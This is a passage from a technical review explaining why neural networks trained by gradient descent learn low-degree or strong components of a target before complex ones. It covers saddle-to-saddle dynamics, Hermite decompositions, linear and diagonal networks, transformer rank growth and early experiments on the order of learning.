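# Incremental and Saddle-to-Saddle Learning in SGD: Why Networks Learn Low-Order Parts of a Target Before High-Order Ones

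## The setting: target functions as sums of simple and complex parts

Incremental learning is the tendency of a neural network to fit a target function in stages of increasing complexity. The error stays almost level for a long time, drops quickly, then levels off at a lower value, and this may happen several times. After the first drop the network computes a crude approximation of the target, and each later drop adds a more complicated piece. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, collect reports of this pattern in fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. They also note that changing only the starting weights can make the error fall smoothly in the same architectures.

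The order in which a network learns the parts of a target matters in practice because training always stops at some point. If complexity grows with time, then stopping early limits the complexity of the final function, as Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2024) point out in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*. Rawal and DeWeese (2026) note in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* that the final model lacks whatever the network has not learned when the compute budget runs out. Most of the theory uses a simplified setting, with a simple kind of network, random inputs and a known target, so that one can write the target as a sum of parts and follow each part through training.

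### The network and its training

A two-layer network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and passes it to m hidden neurons. Neuron i forms a weighted sum of the inputs, wᵢ·x, may add a constant bᵢ (its bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output adds up the neurons with output weights aᵢ:

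f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Training adjusts the weights to bring f close to a target function f\*. The squared loss, half the average of (f\*(x) − f(x))², measures the distance between them. Theorists usually average over the whole input distribution rather than a finite dataset, and the exact statements below hold for that average.

Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving all weights a small step in the direction of steepest descent. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from one example or a small batch. In online SGD, every step uses a new example, so with one example per step the number of steps equals the number of examples. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) uses online SGD. Gradient flow is the limit of very small steps, in which the weights follow a differential equation. It is easier to analyse, and Berthier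 and colleagues bound how far SGD deviates from it in their setting.

A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but some direction still lowers the loss. A simple example is a network with two weights that computes a·w·x, where the input x is a single standard Gaussian number and the target is x itself. The loss is ½(1 − aw)². Its gradient is zero at a = w = 0, but raising both weights together lowers the loss, so the origin is a saddle. If both weights start at 0.01 and follow gradient flow, each obeys da/dt = a(1 − a²) and grows exponentially while it is small. The loss takes about 3.1 units of time to fall by a tenth, and then only 1.8 more to fall to a tenth of its starting value. The slow first phase is called a plateau. Starting both weights at 0.0001 lengthens the plateau to about 7.8 units, but the second phase still takes 1.8. Larger networks have the same saddle at the origin.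 *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) reports that it dominates the first phase of gradient descent in deep ReLU networks when the initial weights are small. If the weights leave one saddle and then pass close to another, the loss shows a second plateau. This is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

Whether there is a first plateau, and how long it lasts, depends on the initialisation, the random starting values of the weights. "Small initialisation" covers two choices in this literature. One sets all weights near zero, as in the example. The other, the mean-field initialisation, keeps the hidden weights at ordinary size and gives each neuron an output coefficient aᵢ/m of order 1/m. Standard software settings make that coefficient larger, of order 1/√m. With coefficients of order 1/√m, a very wide network can change its output substantially while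 each hidden neuron moves only about 1/√m, or a hundredth for 10,000 neurons. The hidden features stay nearly fixed, so the network behaves like a kernel method, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features (the fixed-feature regime). With coefficients of order 1/m, the hidden weights have to move substantially for the output to change much, and this is the feature-learning regime. Berthier and colleagues choose it because a kernel method cannot learn a function of one unknown direction from a number of examples polynomial in d.

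### Targets that depend on a few hidden directions

The standard test targets are single-index and multi-index functions. A single-index target has the form f\*(x) = φ(u·x), where u is an unknown unit vector and the link function φ takes one variable. A multi-index target depends on x only through its projections onto a few directions. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, trace both models to a long tradition in statistics, where they were used for dimension reduction. If x has d = 1,000 dimensions and the target depends on two directions, the other 998 are irrelevant. The learner has to find the relevant directions as well as the shape of the function along them. Random hidden weights give it little information about these directions, because the inner product of a random unit vector with u is typically about 1/√d in size, or around 0.03 for d = 1,000.

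### Splitting a function by degree

The plain powers 1, z, z², … are an awkward set of building blocks, because they overlap. If z is a standard Gaussian number, z² has average 1, so part of z² is merely a constant. Hermite polynomials take the overlap out. The first five, scaled so that each has an average square of one, are

- He₀ = 1
- He₁ = z
- He₂ = (z² − 1)/√2
- He₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6
- He₄ = (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24

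Some papers leave out the square roots, so their coefficients differ by a factor of √k! at degree k. For Gaussian z, the polynomials are orthogonal, meaning that the average of Heⱼ·Heₖ is zero whenever j and k differ. Every function φ with a finite average square is a sum of terms φₖHeₖ(z), where φₖ is the average of φ·Heₖ. The information exponent is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 for which φₖ is nonzero, and it largely governs how hard the hidden direction is to find. For several Gaussian coordinates, the building blocks are products with one factor per coordinate, and the degrees of the factors add, so He₂(z₁)·He₁(z₂) has degree three.

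The error f\* − f can be written as a sum of Hermite terms with coefficients eₖ. Squaring this sum gives squared terms and cross terms 2eⱼeₖHeⱼHeₖ. The cross terms average to zero, so the loss is half the sum of the eₖ². When the error involves many input coordinates, there are several Hermite products of each degree, and grouping them by degree again gives a loss with one non-negative term per degree.

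For a single-index target and a wide network in high dimension, with hidden weights of length one and no biases, Berthier and colleagues bring this down to

loss = ½ Σₖ (φₖ − (σₖ/m) Σᵢ aᵢsᵢᵏ)²

Here σₖ is the activation's Hermite coefficient at degree k, and sᵢ is the overlap of neuron i with the hidden direction. The network's contribution at degree k contains the k-th power of the overlaps, which shrinks quickly as k grows when the overlaps are small. For example, an overlap of 0.03 becomes 0.0009 at degree two and 0.000027 at degree three. If σₖ is zero, the k-th term cannot change, whatever the weights are.

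Orthogonality separates the terms of the loss, but the training dynamics stay coupled because the same aᵢ and sᵢ appear in every bracket. Progress at one degree can therefore help or disturb progress at another, and the split alone does not force the network to learn low degrees first. The split also depends on the input distribution. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, treat Gaussian inputs whose coordinates have unequal variances, and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation to keep the form with one term per component. For photographs or text, polynomials of different degrees are generally correlated, so the Hermite split no longer holds exactly.

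When every input coordinate is +1 or −1, the building blocks are simpler. They are the products of distinct coordinates, called parities, such as x₁, x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃, together with the constant 1. Squares never appear because xᵢ² = 1. The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) prove that every function of n such inputs is a sum of the 2ⁿ parities in exactly one way, and that the parities are orthonormal under uniformly random inputs. For example, the function that equals 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both +1 and 0 otherwise is ¼ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ + ¼x₁x₂. It has one part of degree zero, two of degree one and one of degree two, and each of the four contributes 1/32 to the loss of a network that outputs zero.

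### A worked example

Berthier and colleagues use the link function φ = He₀ − He₁ − (2/3)He₂ in their simulations. Putting in the polynomials gives

φ(z) = 1 − z − (√2/3)(z² − 1) = (1 + √2/3) − z − (√2/3)z²

or roughly 1.471 − z − 0.471z². (Their expanded line has 1 − √2/3 as the constant, apparently a sign slip, since the average of φ would then be about 0.06 and not the 1 that the Hermite form requires.) The coefficients are 1, −1 and −2/3, so the three loss terms are ½, ½ and ½ · 4/9 = 2/9. Suppose that the network starts with output zero and fits one degree after another:

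| Degrees fitted | Network's output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 11/9 ≈ 1.22 |
| 0 | 1 | 13/18 ≈ 0.72 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 − z | 2/9 ≈ 0.22 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | φ(z) | 0 |

A learner that can only output a constant does best with 1, the average of φ, rather than 1.471, the constant in the expanded polynomial. Learning the quadratic part later adds its own constant. So learning the degree-zero part means learning the average, and learning the degree-one part means finding the best straight line.

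The table also gives the heights at which plateaus should appear if the network learns strictly by degree. A curve that stalls near 0.22 is consistent with learning by degree but doesn't prove it, because a network that has half-learned several components can be at the same height. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring each component separately.

### ReLU's Hermite coefficients

The activation's coefficients determine which degrees a network without biases can reach. For ReLU, *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan, 2021) gives them in closed form: 1/√(2π) at degree zero, ½ at degree one, and (−1)^((k−2)/2) · (k−3)!!/√(2πk!) at even degrees k ≥ 2, where (k−3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to k−3 and (−1)!! = 1. The coefficients are zero at odd degrees from three on.

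| Degree | Coefficient | Value | Share of ReLU's average square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/√(2π) | 0.399 | 31.8% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 1/√(4π) | 0.282 | 15.9% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1/√(48π) | −0.081 | 1.3% |

ReLU equals z/2 + |z|/2, a straight line plus a function that is symmetric about zero. A symmetric function has no odd components, so the odd-degree coefficients above degree one are zero. The even-degree coefficients shrink slowly with degree k, in proportion to k^(−5/4) according to *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024), which also confirms that their signs alternate.

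Adding a bias changes which of the activation's coefficients are zero. For the shifted activation max(0, z + b), the formula of Awasthi and colleagues gives a degree-three coefficient of −b·e^(−b²/2)/√(12π), which is about −0.072 for b = 0.5. A bias of exactly 1 or −1 makes the degree-four coefficient zero. The targets that a ReLU network in a theorem can fit therefore depend on whether the theorem allows biases.

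### What can come in order

Degree is only one way to rank the parts of a function. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) observes that the literature uses several non-equivalent notions of simplicity, and that people often treat results about one as if they applied to the others.

Some researchers rank the parts of a target by frequency and find that networks fit slow oscillations before fast ones. In the theory of linear networks, which have no activation function, the ranking is by singular value. The target is a matrix that maps inputs to several outputs, and it decomposes into patterns of different strength. The network learns the strong patterns first, though all of them have degree one. Abbe and colleagues track the input directions that the network has found so far. On z₁ + z₁z₂, the network finds the first coordinate from the linear term, and the product then makes the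 second easier to find. Zhang and colleagues count hidden units. In their account, the network behaves at each stage like a narrower one, whose number of units is the effective width, and for ReLU each stage adds kinks to the function.

These rankings agree on some targets and disagree on others. The function sin(10z) has one frequency but Hermite components of every odd degree. The sum He₂(z₁) + … + He₂(z₁₀) has a single degree but depends on ten directions. The most troublesome case is max(0, z), which is a single neuron and depends on one direction but has components of infinitely many degrees. A ReLU network that learns this neuron in one step fits parts of degrees 0, 1, 2, 4 and higher together, so its loss curve can show a clean drop that is unrelated to degree.

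## Plateaus and saddles in small and linear networks, from 1995

In the mid-1990s, two physicists found a way to describe the training of a small nonlinear network exactly, including its plateau. Later work on linear networks found a simpler mechanism with a formula for each step, and most saddle-to-saddle theory since then extends that formula.

### Hidden units that have not yet specialised

Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, studied the soft committee machine, a two-layer network whose output is the sum of its K hidden units. Training changes only the hidden weights, and the output weights stay at one. The activation is erf(z/√2), a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. A student network learns by online SGD to match a teacher network of the same kind. With N inputs, the student has K·N weights, but its error depends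 only on the inner products, or overlaps, among the student's and teacher's weight vectors. As N grows, the randomness of individual examples averages out, and these few overlaps obey ordinary differential equations in which one unit of time stands for N examples.

Saad and Solla's *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* analyses a student network with three hidden units that learns from a teacher with three orthogonal weight vectors of length one. The error drops fast, stays near 0.0203 for a long time, and then falls towards zero. On the plateau, all three student vectors equal 0.258 times the sum of the teacher's vectors, so no student unit matches a particular teacher unit. This symmetric state is an unstable fixed point of the learning equations. The random starting weights differ slightly between units, and these differences grow. The plateau ends when the units specialise,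 with each student vector turning towards one teacher vector and away from the other two.

This plateau also fits an ordering by degree. The degree-one Hermite coefficient of erf(z/√2) is 1/√π, so the degree-one part of the three-unit teacher has an average square of 3/π ≈ 0.955, out of a total of 1. A student that outputs zero has an error of 0.5, and the best linear function has an error of about 0.0225. By the same formulas, the degree-one part of the symmetric state equals the teacher's exactly. On the plateau, the student has learned all of the linear part and about a tenth of the rest, and the missing pieces have degree three or higher. A single hidden unit with output weight three could compute the same function as the student. The plateau is therefore consistent with learning in order of either degree or effective width, and this experiment can't be used to distinguish the two.

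The plateau's length depends on how unequal the hidden units are at the start and on the learning rate. Saad and Solla drew the initial overlaps from between 0 and 10⁻¹², far below the 1/√N typical of random vectors, and this lengthens the plateau. For small learning rates, the plateau's length is inversely proportional to the rate. Raising the rate shortens the plateau only up to a point, because above roughly √3π/K (to first order in 1/K) the perfect solution becomes unstable.

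### Narrow networks inside wide ones

The symmetric plateau is an example of a more general phenomenon. In *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fukumizu and Amari (1999) proved that every critical point (a point where the gradient is zero) of a network with H − 1 hidden units gives lines of critical points in the network with H units.

The construction starts with the narrower network at its critical point and replaces one hidden unit, with output weight v, by two copies. Both copies keep the original's input weights, and their output weights are λv and (1 − λ)v, so the network's function is the same for every λ. The gradient for each copy's output weight equals the original unit's, which is zero. The gradient for the copies' input weights is λ or 1 − λ times the original's, which is also zero. So every λ gives a critical point of the wider network,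 and together these points form a line on which the loss is constant.

To make progress, the two copies have to become different. Fukumizu and Amari computed the curvature of the loss in the direction that separates them and found λ(1 − λ)v² times a matrix A that depends on the data and on the narrower network. When A has both positive and negative eigenvalues, some direction always lowers the loss, and the entire line consists of saddles. When all eigenvalues have the same sign, the line splits at λ = 0 and λ = 1, where λ(1 − λ) changes sign. The points between them are local minima and the rest are saddles, or the other way round, depending on the sign of the eigenvalues. The theorem assumes that the narrower network is at a strict local minimum and has one output, but it holds for any loss function and needs no special data. The proofs use tanh, with extensions to other sigmoid and bell-shaped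 activations, and later work has extended the idea to ReLU, convolutional and attention networks.

SGD can stall for a long time near a line of critical points when some are local minima and the rest are saddles. Gradient descent pulls the weights onto the stretch of minima, noise moves them along it at random, and they escape once they reach the saddles. Fukumizu and Amari showed this with three tanh units, two inputs and 100 training examples. They started the weights close to such a local minimum and trained on one example at a time. The error stayed nearly level for about 50,000 passes through the data, then dropped steeply. Because they chose to start near the minimum, the simulation shows that such a plateau can occur but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training runs into one. They left open whether points of this type are the only cause of plateaus.

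### Linear networks, one mode at a time

Neither analysis gives a simple formula for when each step happens. To get one, theorists removed the activation function. A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x, which is no more expressive than a single matrix, but its training is still nonlinear because the loss depends on a product of weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved this training in closed form in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

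They assumed whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Learning then depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode pairs an input pattern with an output pattern, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two are correlated. For each mode, the network has one vector of weights from the input pattern to the hidden layer and another from the hidden layer to the output pattern. The network has learned the mode when the inner product of these two vectors equals s.

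In general the modes disturb each other, because they share hidden units. Saxe and colleagues chose starting weights that prevent this, giving every mode its own direction in the hidden layer, orthogonal to all the others. Two numbers per mode then suffice, the size p of the weight coming in and the size q of the weight going out. Gradient flow gives

dp/dt = q(s − pq)  and  dq/dt = p(s − pq).

The difference p² − q² never changes, so if p and q start equal they stay equal. Write a = pq for the strength with which the network currently represents the mode. By the product rule, da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a), and with p = q this becomes

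da/dt = 2a(s − a).

This is the logistic equation. While a is small it grows like e^(2st), and as it nears s the growth dies out. Separating the variables and integrating from a₀ gives the time to reach any value a:

t = (1/2s) · ln[ a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a)) ].

When a₀ is small, a reaches s/2, half its final height, at time (1/2s) ln(s/a₀). The two-weight network from the opening section, which computes a·w·x, is the case s = 1.

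When a target has two modes, s = 3 and s = 1, and both start at a₀ = 0.0001, the strong mode reaches half its final value at ln(30,000)/6 ≈ 1.72 and the weak one at ln(10,000)/2 ≈ 4.61. The loss, ½(3 − a₁)² + ½(1 − a₂)², starts near 5, falls to about 0.5 once the network has learned the strong mode, and falls to zero once it has learned the weak one. How flat the curve is at 0.5 depends on the starting size, but the time a mode takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final value does not. That time is ln(81)/(2s), which is 0.73 for the strong mode and 2.20 for the weak one.

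| Starting value a₀ | Half height, s = 3 | Half height, s = 1 | Time between strong mode at 90% and weak mode at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 2.30 | −0.12 (they overlap) |
| 0.0001 | 1.72 | 4.61 | 1.42 |
| 0.00000001 | 3.25 | 9.21 | 4.49 |

As in the two-weight network, a smaller initialization lengthens only the plateaus. With a₀ = 0.01, the network still learns the modes in the same order, but there is no plateau between them.

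The plateaus occur near saddles. Saxe and colleagues note, from earlier work on linear networks, that each fixed point corresponds to a choice of which modes are present. All of them are unstable except the one that contains the strongest modes, as many as the hidden layer can represent. In the example, the plateau near 0.5 corresponds to the saddle where the strong mode is present and the weak one is absent. The network's matrix has rank one at that saddle, so a single hidden unit could represent it.

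In a one-layer linear network, each mode obeys da/dt = s − a, so at any given time every mode has covered the same fraction of the distance to its final value s, and learning is not staged. The staged behaviour comes from multiplying two small weights together, which makes each weight's growth rate proportional to the other's size.

The derivation assumes whitened inputs, starting weights already aligned with the modes, and p = q. Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations that started from small random weights. Their data had 32 items, each with 1,000 features generated by a branching process on a tree. The formula matched the linear network reasonably well, and a tanh network too, although they expected the match for nonlinear networks to depend on the problem. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) helps explain why alignment is a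 mild assumption. From a small random start, the network's singular directions line up with the target's before the loss changes, and the singular values grow afterwards. In very high dimension, however, the separate steps merge into a smooth curve.

The theory explains why a network learns in stages and why it learns strong patterns first. It doesn't address whether a network learns degree-two terms after degree-one terms, because every mode is linear in the input.

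### Correlated inputs and deeper networks

Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, replaced the assumption of whitened inputs with the assumption that the input covariance and the input-output correlations are (almost) diagonal in the same basis. This holds exactly for a linear autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. Each mode then has a correlation strength σ and an input variance λ, and the network ends up representing it with strength σ/λ.

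Their theorem shows that the learning curve becomes an exact staircase as the initial weights shrink to zero. If the initial weights have size e^(−δ) and time is measured in units of δ, the strength of each mode converges, as δ goes to infinity, to a step function that is zero before time 1/σ and σ/λ after it. In ordinary time the steps keep a fixed width while the plateaus grow in proportion to δ, so after rescaling the steps become vertical. Gidel and colleagues proved that gradient descent with finite, sufficiently small steps learns the modes in the same sequence, and confirmed that a one-layer model learns its components simultaneously.

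They describe the stretches between steps as reduced-rank regression, the best linear fit under a cap on the rank, with the cap rising by one at each step. This description may not hold when input variances differ, because the network first learns the mode that grows fastest from near zero, which need not be the one that reduces the loss most. A mode's switching time depends on σ alone, while learning it reduces the loss by σ²/(2λ). For example, a mode with σ = 3 and λ = 10 switches on before a mode with σ = 2 and λ = 1, although the first reduces the loss by 0.45 and the second by 2. The two rankings agree for whitened inputs and for autoencoders, where σ = λ.

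Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied how small the initialisation must be for incremental learning in a toy model. Each mode is a single weight raised to the power N, where N plays the role of depth. The mode's strength a then follows da/dt = a^(2−2/N)(s − a), where s is its target value. They called the learning of two modes incremental if the stronger one is nearly complete, say at 90%, before the weaker one has passed a small fraction, say 10%, and worked out the largest starting value at which this happens.

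For depth two, the threshold on a₀ depends exponentially on how close the modes are. With strengths 3 and 1, a₀ must be below about 0.007, which matches the table above. With strengths 1.1 and 1, the same condition gives about 3.5 × 10⁻²¹. For depth three, Gissin and colleagues' bounds put the threshold for 1.1 and 1 between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴. This corresponds to individual weights of roughly 0.005 to 0.05, which one could plausibly use.

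The difference comes from how a mode grows when it is near zero. At depth two its growth rate is proportional to its size, so the escape time is only logarithmic in 1/a₀, and a 10% difference in strength changes a fairly short wait by 10%. At depth three the growth rate is proportional to a^(4/3), which is much slower for tiny a, so the escape time grows like a₀^(−1/3). The wait is then so long compared with the rise that follows that even a 10% difference in strength separates the modes. Gissin and colleagues also proved a similar exponential condition for gradient descent at depth two, with a learning rate of at most about 0.83 divided by the largest mode strength. Their theorem covers the toy model with Gaussian inputs and an aligned, uniform start. They studied larger models through experiments, including depth-4 matrix sensing (recovering a matrix from a few linear measurements) and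 convolutional linear networks.

### When the modes do not stay put

All of these formulas rely on modes that the data fix in advance, but in many problems the modes are not fixed. If the task is to fill in the missing entries of a matrix, for example, the error on the observed entries changes after every step, and so does the direction in which the loss falls fastest, so the stages have to be recomputed as training goes on.

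Greedy low-rank learning starts at the zero matrix, finds the rank-one direction in which the loss falls fastest, and adds a tiny amount of it. It then descends with the rank held at one until progress stops, and repeats from there with the rank raised by one. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) showed that gradient flow on a product of matrices behaves like this procedure when the initial weights are small, according to *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* by Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues. Jacot and colleagues (2021) independently reached a similar description for deep linear networks, and did not need the layers to start balanced (the matrix version of p = q). They described gradient flow as moving past a series of saddles, with the rank of the network's matrix going up by one at each.

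Boix-Adserà and colleagues note that analyses up to this point had proved only the first stage of the saddle-to-saddle picture. Later stages are harder to analyze because the remaining weights are no longer small random numbers after the first escape. Each has grown or shrunk by its own factor during the first plateau, and predicting which weight will grow large next requires knowing those factors.

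### Coordinates that switch on one by one

Berthier (2022) proved staged learning for the whole trajectory in a still simpler model, the diagonal linear network. This network predicts with a vector β = u ⊙ v, the coordinate-by-coordinate product of two weight vectors, so each input coordinate has its own pair of weights. Its prediction is linear in the input, as in ordinary linear regression. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, gave a complete description of the trajectory, assuming only that the columns of the data matrix are in general position, which holds with probability one for continuous data.

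Pesme and Flammarion first show that every critical point is either a global minimum or a saddle, and that each saddle is the best fit using only some fixed subset of the coordinates. Then they let the initial size α go to zero and measure time in units of ln(1/α). In that limit the path becomes piecewise constant. It jumps from one saddle to the next and ends at the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values |β₁| + |β₂| + …, a criterion that favours few nonzero coordinates.

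The jump times follow from a running total. For each coordinate, let S be the negative gradient of the loss summed over rescaled time. While S is positive, that coordinate of β has size about ½α^(2−2S). As α goes to zero, this size vanishes if S is below 1 and becomes substantial when S reaches 1. So a coordinate stays at zero while S is strictly between −1 and 1, and it can be positive only when S is 1 and negative only when S is −1.

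Their two-coordinate example has the true solution β = (−0.2, 2). The saddles they list imply a data matrix with XᵀX equal to 1 and 0.1 on the diagonal and 0.2 off it. Following the rule gives this schedule:

| Rescaled time | β | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | (0, 0) | 0.070 |
| 10 to 13.3 | (0.2, 0) | 0.060 |
| 13.3 to 46.7 | (0, 1.6) | 0.006 |
| after 46.7 | (−0.2, 2) | 0 |

At the origin the totals grow at rates 0.1 and 0.08, so the first coordinate reaches 1 at time 10 and switches on. The second total is at 0.8 by then, grows at 0.06 afterwards, and reaches 1 at time 13.3. With both totals at 1, both coordinates must be non-negative, and the best such fit is (0, 1.6), so the first coordinate switches off again. It can return with the correct negative sign only after its total falls from 1 to −1, which takes another 33.3 units of time.

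The network learned the first coordinate with the wrong sign, dropped it, and relearned it much later. The two inputs are correlated, so the first initially served as a stand-in for the second. Incremental learning therefore doesn't guarantee that each stage keeps what the previous one found. Even in this model, complexity only roughly grows with time. The number of nonzero coordinates goes 0, 1, 1, 2, and Pesme and Flammarion's theorem also allows it to fall.

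### Rank increase in transformers

A product of two small weights also appears in nonlinear architectures. An attention head in a transformer combines information from different positions in the input using four weight matrices, called key, query, value and output. The head's result depends on these matrices only through two products, key times query and value times output. Boix-Adserà and colleagues used this structure to prove that a simplified transformer learns in stages.

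Their theorem covers any network of the form h(x; u ⊙ v), where u and v are weight vectors and h has two continuous derivatives. A transformer has this form if its attention matrices are diagonal and are the only weights trained. Suppose all weights start at size α and follow gradient flow. Each coordinate at first grows exponentially at a rate |g|, the size of the loss gradient for the product at that coordinate, so it needs a time of about ln(1/α)/|g| to reach ordinary size. The coordinate with the largest |g| gets there first, while the others are still negligible. The network then settles at a new stationary point within a time that does not depend on α, and the next plateau begins. As α goes to zero, each stage lasts a time proportional to ln(1/α) and switches on at most one new coordinate. In the transformer, this raises the rank of one product in one head by at most one.

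To allow a nonlinear h, the theorem makes several assumptions about the training path. At each stage, one coordinate must become active before any other, each stationary point must be a strict local minimum among the coordinates already active, and small disturbances must not change where the network settles. Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked these conditions numerically on a toy attention head but did not derive them from the data. The smoothness condition excludes ReLU. The theorem also excludes losses with exponential tails, such as cross-entropy without regularisation, because the weights may grow forever and never settle at a minimum.

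The agreement is good in the toy model. They trained one diagonal attention head with starting sizes from 0.1 down to 10⁻³². As the starting size shrank, the loss curves, plotted in rescaled time, converged to a staircase, and some steps were already visible at 0.01.

In larger experiments, Boix-Adserà and colleagues dropped the assumptions. They trained all layers of vision transformers on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and of the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They used cross-entropy and replaced gradient flow with Adam, a common optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. Standard initial weights have high rank, so they measured the stable rank of the change from the initial weights. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so a matrix with three equal singular values and no other nonzero ones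 has stable rank three. The stable rank of the change rose gradually during training and stayed low compared with that of the initial weights. In a six-layer vision transformer on CIFAR-10, smaller starting weights gave lower final ranks and more distinct stages.

This is good evidence that training at standard settings adds a low-rank change that grows over time, but it is weaker evidence for saddles, because the stable rank can rise gradually without the loss ever plateauing. For the large models, Boix-Adserà and colleagues report a gradual rise in rank, with no staircase in the loss. Rank is also a property of the weight matrices and is not directly related to the polynomial degree of the function the transformer computes.

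### What the noise in SGD changes

Nearly all of these theorems concern gradient flow, which has no randomness. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied how sampling random batches affects mode-by-mode learning. They modeled online SGD as a stochastic differential equation, which adds random fluctuations to gradient flow, with a size that depends on the current weights. This equation splits into a separate stochastic equation for each mode when the inputs are whitened Gaussian and the weights stay balanced and aligned with the target.

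In a two-layer network trained on labels without noise, the fluctuations in a mode's strength a have variance 8(η/b)a²(s − a)² per unit of time, where η is the learning rate and b the batch size. For the mode with s = 3, this is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ · η/b at the starting value a = 0.0001, about 40 · η/b at half height, and zero once the network has learned the mode. The noise is therefore almost absent on the plateau and strongest halfway through the rise. On the plateau, its typical size is proportional to a, so it can speed up or slow down the exponential growth but can't carry the mode across the plateau in a single jump.

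Corlouer and colleagues compared SGD with gradient descent in linear networks trained from small weights. In a six-layer network and a target with five singular values, SGD learned the modes in the same descending order as gradient descent, with the same kind of plateaus, but took longer. In their equation for each mode, the mode's strength converges exactly to its target when there is no label noise, as it does under gradient flow. With label noise, it keeps fluctuating around a value close to the target, with a variance proportional to the learning rate.

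The theory correctly predicts the order in which SGD learns the modes, but not how quickly it learns them. In one comparison, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the continuous equation took about 30. Corlouer and colleagues also found that the alignment assumption does not always hold during training, although the qualitative predictions still held.

Noise matters more in some related models. Corlouer and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion that SGD noise leads diagonal linear networks to sparser solutions than gradient flow does. On Fukumizu and Amari's flat segments of local minima, gradient flow would stay forever, so SGD can escape only through its noise.

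## Experiments from 2017 on, and the explanation from fixed features

Linear networks learn strong patterns before weak ones, but all of these patterns are linear in the input. From 2017 on, experimenters looked for an order of learning in ordinary nonlinear networks, at first on images and later on text. Different groups ranked different things, such as training examples, functions, frequencies or statistics of the data, and only some of these rankings are closely related to polynomial degree. The first theory that gives an order by degree came from studying networks with fixed features.

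### Easy examples and linear classifiers

Deep networks can fit a training set with entirely random labels, yet they usually generalise well when the labels are real. This led Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) to ask, in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, whether networks fit real data and noise in the same way. They trained a two-layer ReLU network for one pass through the training data from each of 100 random starts, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time. On pure noise images, the error rates varied between examples about as much as they would if every example were equally hard.

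They then gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples in MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. To measure complexity, Arpit and colleagues counted the images whose predicted class they could change by altering each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. The proportion of such images rose during training and then levelled off, with a sharp rise when the network began to fit the wrong labels. A survey, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), attributes the order of learning to the gradients. Examples that share a pattern push the weights in the same direction, while the gradients of mislabelled examples partly cancel.

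This is the order in which networks learn examples, and it gives little information about degree. An image can be easy because it looks like many others, whatever the degree of the function that classifies it.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared functions instead. They asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier can explain. Let Y be the true label, F the network's prediction and L the linear classifier's prediction. The mutual information I(F;Y) is the number of bits that F reveals about Y, and I(F;Y|L) is the number of bits that F still reveals to someone who already knows L. The difference

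μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)

is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for. Nakkiran and colleagues computed μ as a share of I(F;Y) at the step where the network first performed as well as the linear classifier. Two equally accurate classifiers agree to some extent by chance, so they repeated the calculation with a random classifier that was just as informative about the label.

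| Task | Best linear accuracy | Share explained by linear classifier | Share explained by random classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animal or object | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Sinusoid | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

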